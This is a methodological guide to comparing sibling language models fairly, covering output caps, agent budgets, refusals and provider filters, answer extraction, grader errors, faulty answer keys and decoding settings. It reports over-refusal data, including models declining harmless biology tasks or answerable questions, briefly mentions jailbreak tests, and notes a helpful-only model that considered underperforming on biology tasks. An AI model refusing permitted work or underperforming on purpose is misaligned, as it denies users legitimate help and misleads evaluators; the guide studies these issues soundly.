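The first step is to find out how each answer ended. Most serving software returns a stop reason, which distinguishes a model that ended its own answer from one that hit the cap. For each sibling, the evaluator should record:

- the cap and the stopping rules
- the truncation rate
- the median length and the upper end of the range, such as the 95th percentile
- the number of reasoning tokens and answer tokens, counted separately where the software allows it

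The separate counts show whether the reasoning left any room for the answer. They matter most when only one of the models reasons before answering, because the same total cap then leaves them very different amounts of space for the answer.

If more than a trivial share of either model's answers are truncated, the next step is to raise the cap, for example by doubling it, until truncation is near zero and the scores stop rising. Verma recommends doing this on a separate set of questions, with a tolerance chosen in advance, and repeating it for each combination of model, task and reasoning mode. For siblings, it is simplest to give all of them the highest cap that any of them needs. The extra room should make little difference to the others, as the second GSM8K sweep showed.

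Rerunning all the questions is better than rerunning only those that were cut off. If a model samples its answers at random, a rerun is a second attempt, and the model with more truncated answers would get more of them. Another option is to save the unfinished text and let the model continue from there.

Some outputs will never finish, even with a higher token cap. Srivastava and colleagues show a case in which Qwen3-4B found the right answer and then filled the rest of its 1,024 tokens with the letter n. Such loops are a fault of the model under the settings used, so the evaluator should count them as failures but report them separately from wrong answers.

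Turning off the reasoning is a quicker fix, but it changes what the evaluator is testing. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models who had invented various things. Two reasoning models often used up their output budget before answering, so the researchers reran them with reasoning disabled, and almost all of the answers were then complete. That was reasonable for a study of which inventors the models name, but in a comparison of ability it could remove the feature that makes one sibling better.

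The final report should give scores at several token budgets, with the truncation rate next to each score. If the larger model trails at 1,024 tokens but leads at 8,192, it needs a larger budget to do better, which is useful to know for customers who pay by the token. If it still trails once both models' scores have stopped rising with the budget, truncation is not the cause. The larger model may have abandoned correct answers during long reasoning, or the scorer may have failed to read its final answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) is a good example of reporting accuracy alongside completion. It tests Qwen3 8B and 32B with a budget of 32,768 tokens and lists each accuracy next to the share of questions that received an answer.

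### Limits on agents

An *agent* is a model that works on a task over many steps, for instance by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Evaluators usually limit an agent's steps, time or spending, and each limit can act like an output cap. The cap on each reply still applies. Tools can also increase the number of tokens a model needs. When Srivastava and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B a calculator and a way to run code, its score rose from 84.4% to 93.5%, and its average output grew from 2,846 to 3,567 tokens.

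Different kinds of limits hurt different models. Suppose each task has a budget of $2, and a step costs 2 cents for the smaller model and 8 cents for the larger one. The smaller model gets 100 steps and the larger one 25. If a task takes 40 steps, the larger model will fail it however capable it is. Limiting both models to 50 steps instead would fix this, but it would penalize a smaller model that works in many short steps. Time limits usually hurt larger models, which tend to run more slowly, and their effect also depends on the hardware and server load.

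The check is otherwise the same as for single answers. The evaluator records whether each run ended because the agent submitted its work, reached a limit on steps, time or budget, or hit a technical failure. If many runs ended at a limit, the evaluator raises that limit for both models until their success rates level off. This can be expensive, because a stuck agent may keep running until it reaches even a much higher limit. A plot of success rate against steps or cost shows whether the larger model's success rate was still rising at the limit.

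A fixed budget works for comparing what each model can do for $2, but in a test of ability, a run that hit the budget limit is unfinished rather than failed.

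## Counting refusals and blocked answers separately from errors

A model with plenty of room to write may still give no answer because it declines the question or a filter stops it. Larger siblings are particularly at risk, since developers have the most reason to filter their most capable models. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked second or 94th on the same science test, depending on how the tester scored its refusals.

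### How missing answers appear in the logs

| What happened | What the evaluator finds |
|---|---|
| Model refusal: the model declines on safety grounds | Text in which the model declines, or a refusal code |
| Provider block: a filter outside the model stops the question or the answer | A refusal code or a fixed message, often with no answer |
| Abstention: the model states that it does not know | An ordinary reply with a normal ending |
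| Handover: a different model answers | An ordinary reply, with the switch recorded somewhere else |

Blocks are easy to miss because they don't look like technical failures. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and a category for the policy area. In a batch, blocked requests are even marked "succeeded", according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Software that checks only for errors will miss these blocks and mark the empty answers wrong.

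The stop reason doesn't always show whether the model or a filter refused. According to a billing guide from Anthropic, both kinds of refusal can have the same stop reason, so the evaluator has to save the category as well.

Handovers are harder to spot because the reply looks like any other. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code records the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. An evaluator who saves only the answers will attribute one model's work to another. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) testing software, avoids this by recording which model produced each piece of text, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes.

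A refusal can also stop an agent partway through a task. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports on tests of a later Claude model on biological data analysis. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started work. Typically, it had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands, so a long transcript doesn't prove that the model was allowed to finish.

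### Measuring who refuses

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, measured model refusals and provider blocks separately. Their benchmark has 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard, for example in an attached protein sequence. They tested ten models, some of them in two agent programs, for a total of 16 configurations, and repeated every task three times.

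A program first searched each transcript for signs that the provider had blocked the answer, such as xAI's message "Content violates usage guidelines" or Anthropic's refusal stop reason. A second model then read the remaining transcripts to find cases where the tested model itself had declined. For Claude models, the first step may have counted some of the model's own refusals as blocks, because both can have the same stop reason.

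Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. In most configurations, the provider's filter caused more refusals than the model did. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%, which is about 7% of the tasks that got past the filter. The 7% figure is more useful to an evaluator measuring the model's caution, and the 44% total is more useful to a biologist choosing a product.

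The filters seemed to react to wording more than to danger. Nearly every configuration refused more of the routine tasks, which mention pathogens and toxins openly, than of the tasks with hidden hazards. A model with a stricter filter than its sibling can therefore lose points on ordinary biology questions it could have answered.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, which its *System Card* (2026) describes. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but additional filters, was open to everyone. The filters look for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Through the API, it was refused unless the customer had chosen to let Opus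 4.8 answer.

Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, and the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) thought Fable 5's broad knowledge suggested it was larger than Anthropic's earlier public models.

Artificial Analysis let Opus 4.8 answer the tasks that Fable 5 refused, about 8% of those in its index of ten tests. Fable 5 came first on the index with a score of 64.9. The refusal rate depended heavily on the test, and Artificial Analysis separately reported a rate of only 2% on office work.

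Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and refused 9% of them. The score includes Opus 4.8's answers to the refused questions, so those questions were not automatically marked wrong. Artificial Analysis lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for its results and includes the fallback in the cost of this test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* also labels the score "with fallback".

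If the refused questions had counted as wrong, Fable 5 would have scored between 44% and 53%, compared with about 46% for Opus 4.8 on the whole test. Fable 5 would have come second only if Opus 4.8 had supplied correct answers to nearly four fifths of the refused questions, far above its usual rate. Fable 5 was therefore probably ahead under either rule.

On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the ranking of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 depended on how refusals were counted. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), from Vals AI, another testing company, gives Fable 5 93.18% with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) gives Opus 4.8 alone 92.42%, so the two were practically tied. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 fell to 55.56%, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports. Its average over Vals AI's main index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of those tasks triggered the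 filters.

The 37.6-point difference between the two GPQA scores is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. If Opus 4.8 was as accurate on the refused questions as on the whole test, Fable 5 refused about 41% of the questions and got about 94% of the rest right.

Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, reports separate results for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and tasks that Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the first group, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The pass rate was 17.6% for the second group and 22.0% for both groups combined. Agents' Last Exam also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but the combined rate implies that Opus 4.8 took over only about 15%, so the two shares probably count different things.

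The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, did not publish a verified score. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

Scores measured with filters on can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later re-released it with a new cybersecurity filter that flagged harmless coding requests more often. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the re-released model scored 54.8% on the programming test APEX-SWE, about ten points lower than in June but still above Opus 4.8's 45.3%.

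### Four ways to score a refusal

Let r be the share of questions refused, a the accuracy on the rest, and f the fallback model's accuracy on the refused questions. The table applies four rules to Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond.

| Rule | Score | Fable 5 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as wrong | (1 − r)a | 55.6% | How often does a customer without a fallback get a correct answer? |
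| Exclude refusals | a | about 94% (estimated) | How accurate is the model when it answers? |
| Rerun without the filter | accuracy on all questions | 94.1% (Mythos 5, tested by Anthropic) | What can the model do? |
| Let another model answer | (1 − r)a + rf | 93.2% | How well does the combined product work? |

Excluding refusals changes which questions count toward a model's score. Fable 5's filters target biology and chemistry, so the GPQA questions it answered were probably weighted toward physics. To compare it with Opus 4.8, an evaluator should score both models on only the questions Fable 5 answered.

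Rerunning recovers missing answers, but the evaluator should not rerun only the refused questions. Wintermute and colleagues found that refusals varied between runs, so a selective rerun would favor the sibling that refuses more, as it does with truncated answers. Rewording the refused questions could also favor that sibling, since the new wording may be easier. The cleanest rerun gives both siblings all the original questions through unfiltered access, if the developer will provide it.

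When a stronger model's refused questions fall back to its weaker sibling, the two models' scores look more alike. Both get the weaker model's answers on those questions, so the gap comes only from the rest. If r is the share of questions refused, and a and o are the stronger and weaker models' accuracies on the rest, the expected gap is (1 − r)(a − o). At r = 100%, the gap is zero however good the stronger model is. On ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program from its compiled form, the cybersecurity filter flagged every task, so any score for Fable 5 would have been Opus 4.8's. Anthropic reported only Mythos 5's result.

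Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, show a milder case. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and the lead over Opus 4.8 fell from 5.3 points for Mythos 5 to 1.6 for Fable 5. If Mythos 5's lead had been spread evenly over the tasks, it would have fallen only to about 4.2 points. The rest of the drop may be chance, or Mythos 5 may be furthest ahead on the kind of task that the filter catches.

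Testers should report r as a share of questions, because other units can give very different figures. For example, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens for the later Fable 5.1. The formulas can't use that figure, since one question may take far more tokens than another.

### When the order is unknown

Nobody outside the developer may be able to rerun the refused questions, but the same worst and best cases as for other lost answers still limit the score:

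(1 − r)a ≤ score on all questions ≤ (1 − r)a + r

The width of the range is r, the refusal rate. In the following invented example, the larger model appears with two different refusal rates.

| Model | Refused | Accuracy on the rest | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2% | 75% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| Larger, strict filter | 12% | 80% | 70.4% | 82.4% |
| Larger, lenient filter | 4% | 80% | 76.8% | 80.8% |

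With the lenient filter, the larger model leads regardless of how it would have done on the questions it refused. With the strict filter, the ranges overlap, so the order is unknown. The larger model would certainly lead if it could correctly answer more than 42.5% of its refused questions, and certainly trail if it could answer fewer than about 26%. Random guessing on four-option questions would get 25% right, so the larger model would need to be only moderately good at the refused subjects to lead.

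Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) provides real results for the same calculation. Fallback models helped with 23 of 267 Terminal-Bench attempts, and counting those as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. The drop equals 16 attempts, so Fable 5.1 passed 211 of the other 244 without help, or 86.5%. Its own score on all 267 would be 79.0% if it failed all 23 assisted attempts and 87.6% if it passed them all. A sibling that scored 83% without refusals could therefore be better or worse than Fable 5.1.

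On GPQA Diamond, the range for Fable 5 is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it. It runs from 55.6% to somewhere between 93.2% and 100%, depending on exactly how many questions Fable 5 refused, and Opus 4.8's 92.4% lies inside it. The true uncertainty is even larger, because these limits don't account for luck in the choice of questions.

### What a refusal rate does not measure

A high refusal rate is often not a sign of good judgment about danger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, in sets of three that asked for the same kind of work on a harmless, a borderline and a dangerous target. Outright refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% of answers.

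Weidener and colleagues ranked the models by Youden's J, here the share of dangerous prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses 95% of dangerous prompts and 90% of harmless ones has a J of only 0.05, while one that refuses 80% of dangerous prompts and 5% of harmless ones has a J of 0.75, although it refuses much less overall. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than that of earlier versions and was no better at catching dangerous requests.

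Nine of 18 frontier models gave hedged, partial help with dangerous prompts. A yes-or-no tally of refusals counts these replies as answers, and a test of ability may then mark them wrong because they are incomplete. An evaluator has to read some of the wrong answers in sensitive subjects to detect this.

### When the model says it does not know

Abstentions need different treatment, because knowing when not to answer is itself a skill. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the protein-design study of the same name, tests this skill. It gives a model a question and a passage to answer it from, but the passage has been altered to include a flaw, such as a contradiction or a missing fact. If the flaw is serious, the model should decline and give the right reason.

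From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, accuracy on answerable questions fell slightly, while accuracy at declining unanswerable ones rose 3.1-fold. A test with only answerable questions would show the small decline but not the large improvement. If a larger model loses two points on answerable questions and gains 20 on unanswerable ones, its total score will be higher when more than one question in 11 is unanswerable. However, Muhamed and colleagues found that across more than 30 models, size did not reliably improve the ability to decline unanswerable questions.

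Declining too often is also a failure. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases where it should have declined on the single-passage version of the test, but it declined more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

OpenAI (2025) found a similar trade-off when it and Anthropic tested each other's models. On tests of factual accuracy without web access, Claude Opus 4 and the cheaper Sonnet 4 declined as many as 70% of the questions. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, OpenAI marked each reply as correct, incorrect or refused. OpenAI's o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers, but o3 nearly always answered, so it gave more of both.

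The music questions show how this affects a comparison of siblings. Opus 4 declined 62% of them and got half of the rest right, or about 19 in every 100 questions. Sonnet 4 declined 81% and got a quarter of the rest right, or about 5 in every 100. Opus 4 gave about four times as many correct answers because it answered twice as many questions and was twice as accurate when it answered.

An answer can be hard to distinguish from an abstention. When asked for the title of the second video uploaded to YouTube, Opus 4 replied that the video was hard to identify because some early videos had been deleted, and the grader accepted this as correct. Sonnet 4 replied that it had no reliable information, which counted as a refusal.

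The formula's upper limit is less realistic for abstentions than for blocks, because a model would probably get most of the questions it abstains on wrong but may be able to answer the ones a filter blocks.

### Tests without the safeguards

Developers can measure how much filters lower a model's score by testing it without them. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 provide this measurement for Fable 5. Mythos 5 scored 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, compared with 49.8% for Opus 4.8. Together with the 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, this is good evidence that filters caused Fable 5's low score when refusals were counted as wrong.

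The model can still decline to answer after the filters are removed. For many of its tests of biological and chemical risk, Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" version with the safeguards against harmful answers removed. Even that version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not change its conclusions. It was also an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic expected its dangerous capabilities to be similar to the final model's but did not compare them directly.

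Anthropic gives some outside evaluators access to versions with fewer safeguards, but most testers can use only the filtered product. They can't confirm that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, or repeat the tests on the blocked questions. But they can check subjects that the filters rarely block. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Vals AI measured 95.0% for Fable 5, close to the 95.5% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5, which makes it more plausible that the models share weights. In biology and cybersecurity, which matter most for forecasts of dangerous capabilities, other outsiders must rely on Anthropic and the few testers it has given access.

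## Checking answer formats, extraction and scoring

A model can give a complete, correct answer and still be marked wrong because the scoring software parsed it incorrectly. To test for this, the evaluator can save both models' full outputs and score them again with a different rule, without rerunning either model. Because the outputs are the same both times, any change in the ranking must come from the scoring rule.

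### Scoring the same text again

Verma scored a single set of Qwen3-8B's answers to the 1,319 GSM8K questions using three plausible rules for finding the final number, and got very different scores.

| Rule for finding the answer | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the text | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after a phrase such as "answer is" or in an equals pattern, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

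The loosest rule did worst because its patterns also matched intermediate sums. If a solution has "3 × 6 = 18" on one line and "18 + 4 = 22" on the next, a rule that takes the first match returns 18 and marks a correct solution wrong. The strict rule missed some answers that continued after the marker or gave their final value later, and the last-number rule recovered 33 more correct answers. But if a model ends with "I checked this in 2 ways", the last-number rule returns 2.

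As with truncation, the ranking changes only if one sibling loses more correct answers than the other. If an extraction rule misses 2% of the smaller model's correct answers and 10% of the larger one's, true accuracies of 75% and 80% become scores of 73.5% and 72%.

Evaluators should publish the exact rule they use to extract and score answers, including how it treats commas, units, percentages, missing answers and several candidate answers. For math, Verma recommends software that recognizes equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, but only after evaluators check it against human-labeled answers.

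### Generated answers and token probabilities

On multiple-choice tests, evaluators can avoid extraction by reading the probabilities of the answer letters. This is also faster, but it works only if the model would naturally produce a letter at that position.

Verma tested Qwen3-14B both ways on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Some runs wrapped the question in the model's usual chat markers (its *chat template*).

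| Scoring method | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated answer | Chat template, no solved examples | 77.2% |
| Generated answer | Chat template, five solved examples | 75.2% |
| Token probabilities | Plain text, five solved examples | 75.8% |
| Token probabilities, first position | Chat template | 21.1% |

The first three results are within two points of each other. The last is below the 25% that random guessing would get. With the chat template, the model's reply did not reliably begin with an answer letter, so the probabilities of those letters at that position were a poor measure of its ability to answer the questions.

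A score below chance is easy to notice, but the mismatch can also cause smaller drops. When Verma repeated the comparison on other model families, the mismatch lowered the score by 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points on Mistral-7B. A score 12.6 points too low is believable for a slightly weaker model. Verma did not establish why the families differed so much. Siblings usually share a template and a tokenizer, so they are more likely to lose similar amounts, but differences in their later training could still make one lose more than the other.

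The order of the solved examples can also affect the score. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its MMLU score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Both siblings should get the same examples in the same order, and testing more than one order helps show whether a gap is real.

### Strict formats and free reasoning

One way to avoid misread answers is to require a fixed format, such as "Answer: C". In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. They ran eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a corrected version of MMLU. Four people then read 1,000 of the outputs and decided which letter, if any, each one gave as its answer. The researchers compared these judgments with the answers extracted using 18 text patterns, token probabilities and xFinder, an AI model trained to extract answers.

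The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, multiplied by 100. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The xFinder column shows results for the 8B version.

| Prompt | Text patterns | Token probabilities | xFinder | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format instructions | 90.7 | 74.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84.3 | not applicable | 89.7 | 97.0 |
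| Fixed answer format | 97.9 | 94.1 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Five solved examples | 97.3 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

When answers follow a fixed format, even matching simple text patterns gives almost exactly the same results as human readers. Every automatic method does noticeably worse when models reason step by step, though people can still read those answers without much trouble.

However, with xFinder reading the answers, the models scored about 1.7 points lower when they had to use the fixed format than when they could answer freely, and about 2.5 points lower on science and math questions. In the humanities, where recalling a fact is often enough, answering freely made little difference. Molfese and colleagues think the true drop in science and math may be larger, since xFinder also misread more of the free answers. A strict format could therefore put whichever sibling benefits more from writing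 out its reasoning at a disadvantage. The study tested no models larger than 8B, so it doesn't show whether that is usually the larger sibling.

Separating the reasoning from the answer avoids most of this trade-off. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, studied whether models choose environmentally harmful options under pressure. With very short output caps, about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models were unreadable. They then let the models finish reasoning and asked in a second request for the chosen option in a fixed data format, with one follow-up question if that failed. On every affected model, 96% to 100% of the answers became readable.

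The second step can recover results, but it can also change the scores of models whose answers were already readable. Those scores shifted by up to about 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. The evaluator should therefore put both siblings through the same procedure and record which step produced each answer.

In a later survey, Northen and Wang got readable choices on only 45% of items from GLM-4.7-Flash, 35% from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 25% from Qwen3.6-27B. They withheld these models' scores and reported the low rates as the finding. Because there were no API errors, they attributed the low rates to the models' failure to commit to a choice. But truncation is another possible explanation, since the budget was 800 tokens and running out of tokens doesn't cause an API error.

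### Comparing unreadable answers

The share of answers that the software can't read is worth measuring separately for each model, since a few points can reverse a close ranking. For example, *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models know different versions of three Python code libraries. One task was to fill in a missing function call, with a short description of the function as a hint. On functions that had stayed the same across versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below its predecessor, Sonnet 4, in all three libraries.

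| Library | Model | Score | Unreadable | Estimated score on readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Sonnet 4 | 83.1% | 0.4% | 83.4% |
| PyTorch | Sonnet 4.6 | 81.9% | 2.8% | 84.3% |
| NumPy | Sonnet 4 | 80.8% | 0.4% | 81.1% |
| NumPy | Sonnet 4.6 | 79.8% | 3.8% | 83.0% |
| SciPy | Sonnet 4 | 90.4% | 0.3% | 90.7% |
| SciPy | Sonnet 4.6 | 84.9% | 3.3% | 87.8% |

The last column assumes that unreadable answers were as common on unchanged functions as on the whole task. Under that assumption, Sonnet 4.6 moves ahead on PyTorch and NumPy but stays behind on SciPy. Even if all its unreadable SciPy answers were correct, its score would rise only to 88.2%, which is still behind, so something else must explain the rest of that gap.

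Cipollone and colleagues trace the unreadable answers to internal reasoning that leaked into the reply. On a simpler task, naming a function from its description, almost every reply was readable and Sonnet 4.6 led on unchanged functions in all three libraries. These are two generations of a model rather than two sizes, but the same thing could happen between siblings. Among the study's three Qwen3.5 models, the unreadable share on the NumPy version of the fill-in task fell with size, from 2.0% at 35B to 0.7% at 397B, which slightly exaggerated the largest model's lead.

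An average rate of unreadable answers can also hide differences between difficulty levels. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (Yadav, Yadav and Goyal, 2026) reports on three small Qwen2.5 models trained on math problems and required to put the final answer between two tags. On the four easier levels, 3.3% to 8.1% of the 1.5B model's outputs lacked a readable answer, compared with 18.1% on the hardest level. The 3B model's rate peaked at 13.3%, and the 0.5B model's rose from 12.9% to 20.2%.

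Some of these outputs repeated the same line until they ran out of tokens. Others contained a sound derivation but ended with a badly formatted answer or one missing a minus sign. A lenient scoring rule should accept bad formatting but not a missing minus sign, which is a mathematical error.

### Errors by AI graders

Many evaluators now use a second AI model to extract or grade answers. This handles varied wording much better than matching text patterns does, but it introduces its own errors.

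Molfese and colleagues found that xFinder rarely detects when an answer contradicts itself. In one case, a model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which was option A, but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". People label such an output as having no valid answer. The researchers built 1,000 examples like this, and the 8B xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them. It flagged 10.9% of another 1,000 outputs that contained arguments for several options.

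An extractor may also answer the question itself. Given texts that committed to no option, the 8B xFinder still picked a letter in up to 59% of cases on the MMLU questions, depending on the wording. With the wording that produced the 59%, 68% of the letters it picked were correct. A model that writes vague answers can thus get credit for correct answers that the extractor supplied, and a sibling that writes vague answers more often gets more of that credit. The 0.5B xFinder picked letters even more often with one wording, but was right only about as often as chance.

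Grading errors can affect comparisons of behavior as well as knowledge. In one of its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), OpenAI found that Claude models did about as well as o3 after accounting for the AI grader's mistakes. Scoring rules can also be ambiguous. In another test, o3 was told to protect a password and reply "No way..." to anyone who didn't know it. It kept the password secret but used a standard refusal instead. The grader's instructions need to specify whether the test measures secrecy or exact instruction-following, because this response passes only the first.

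### Faulty answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, a stronger model can lose the mark for a correct answer, while a weaker one may gain it by giving the same wrong answer that the key lists.

Scattered errors in the key are unlikely to reverse a ranking by themselves. Suppose a share e of four-option questions has a wrong key, each model is equally accurate on those questions and the others, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the remaining options. A model with true accuracy a then has an expected score of

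S = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a)/3

If a fraction e of the answer keys are wrong, the gap between two models is multiplied by 1 − 4e/3. When 5% are wrong, a ten-point gap becomes about 9.3 points, and the better model still leads.

The danger is greater when the key contains a common misconception. Suppose 12 of the 150 answer keys in a category are wrong. If the smaller model's answers match nine of the wrong keys and the larger model's match two, the smaller model gains a seven-mark advantage, or 4.7 percentage points. The larger model would have to answer seven more of the other 138 questions correctly than the smaller one to draw level.

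Checking every question by hand is slow, so it helps to know where to look. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test tend to do well. On a question with a wrong key, the pattern weakens or reverses. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, turn this into a score for each question:

1. Collect the marks of many models on all the questions.
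2. For each pair of questions, calculate R², the share of the variation in one question's marks that the other's marks can explain, allowing any relationship that runs in a single direction.
3. Make the value negative if models that get one question right tend to get the other wrong.
4. Average each question's values over all its pairs, and review the questions with the lowest averages first.

The method was tested on benchmarks in which earlier studies had identified faulty questions, including ambiguous and badly graded ones. Given a random faulty question and a random sound one, it ranked the faulty one as more suspicious 91% of the time on a high-school math test, 87% on GSM8K and 86% on five MMLU subjects. Ordinary correlations between questions did about as well, at 89%, 87% and 87%, so an evaluator with only a spreadsheet isn't at much of a disadvantage.

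The method needs results from many more models than the two siblings. Hardy and colleagues found that it still compared well with the alternatives when they used 50 sets of answers and 200 questions. It also assumes that the test mostly measures one ability, and it can't distinguish a wrong answer key from an ambiguous question.

A question that larger models really do get wrong more often looks just as suspicious as one with a faulty answer key, so automatically deleting flagged questions could remove a real decline from the benchmark. Someone has to work out the correct answer to each flagged question, preferably without seeing the key or the models' answers.

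### Reading the disagreements

A random sample of outputs works well for estimating how often scoring goes wrong, but it is inefficient for explaining a gap between two models. If 120 of 1,000 questions are discordant (marked correct for only one model), a random sample of 100 will contain only about 12 of them. It is better to read all 120, or a large random sample of them, along with a smaller random sample of all questions to catch errors that affect both models.

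The reviewer should check both the questions only the larger model got right and those only the smaller one did. A reviewer who looks only for points the larger model was wrongly denied will find some, and its score can only go up. Hiding the models' names from the reviewer also helps. For each item, the reviewer records whether the answer was wrong, unreadable, misread by the scorer, or correct but marked wrong because of a faulty answer key.

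Any repair then has to apply to the whole benchmark. If an answer key is wrong, the evaluator corrects it and rescores both models. If an extraction rule fails, the evaluator writes a better one, tests it on hand-labeled outputs that weren't used to design it, and runs it on all the saved text. The evaluator can then recount the items that only one model got right and repeat the significance test.

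The report should give two scores for each model alongside its unreadable rate. The strict score counts only correct answers in the requested format, and the lenient score counts any clear and correct final answer. Suppose the smaller model scores 70% on the strict rule and 71% on the lenient one, while the larger model scores 68% and 74%. The larger model solves more problems but follows the format less reliably. If the larger model instead trails under both rules, and a hand check confirms that the lenient rule extracts both models' answers accurately, extraction doesn't explain its lower score.

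### When a format failure counts

The strict score is the right one when the task itself requires a particular format, provided that the prompt described the format correctly. For example, an agent uses a tool by writing a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format that another program has to read. If a bracket is missing, the program can't run the request. If the real product returns an error message and lets the model try again, the test should too.

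A tool call can parse and still be wrong, so it is useful to report the share of calls that parse separately from the share that are correct. If the larger model chooses the right tool more often but writes more malformed calls, the problem is narrow, and a developer may be able to fix it, for instance by forcing the output into the required format.

In other cases, as with refusals, whether a failure is real depends on the purpose of the study. Sonnet 4.6's leaked reasoning would be a real failure in a study of coding assistants, because a programmer couldn't paste the output straight into a file, but not in a study of the model's knowledge of functions.

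## Matching decoding settings, serving software and numerical precision

The evaluator chooses how the software picks each token, which program runs the model, and how precisely the computer stores the model's parameters (its *weights*). Any of these choices can lower one sibling's score more than the other's. Rescoring saved text can't fix problems that arose while the model was writing it, so checking these choices takes new runs.

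### Temperature

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score z. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a setting called the *temperature*, T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the best token's score is 2 higher than the runner-up's. At a temperature of 1, the best token is about 7 times as likely as the runner-up. At 0.5 it is about 55 times as likely, and at 1.3 only about 5 times. As the temperature approaches zero, the best token's probability approaches 1, and always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. High temperatures make unlikely tokens more common, and a single bad token can ruin a long answer.

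Greedy decoding removes sampling randomness from a comparison, but it can trap reasoning models in loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models on AIME, a high-school math contest, and counted an answer as looping if the same long phrase appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, the 1.5B, 7B and 32B versions of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen looped on 76%, 49% and 37% of their answers. OpenThinker3 looped on 30% at 1.5B and 10% at 7B.

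Their explanation is that the models learned imperfectly from their training data. Suppose the training examples take a useful next step 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time. If a model can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it splits the 70% evenly among them, 14% each. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most likely option, so greedy decoding may choose it repeatedly. A larger sibling is more likely to recognize the useful step.

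Using greedy decoding for both models will therefore tend to lower the smaller sibling's score more and exaggerate the larger one's lead. Raising the temperature removes most of the loops, though the smaller models still write longer answers and may reach an output cap.

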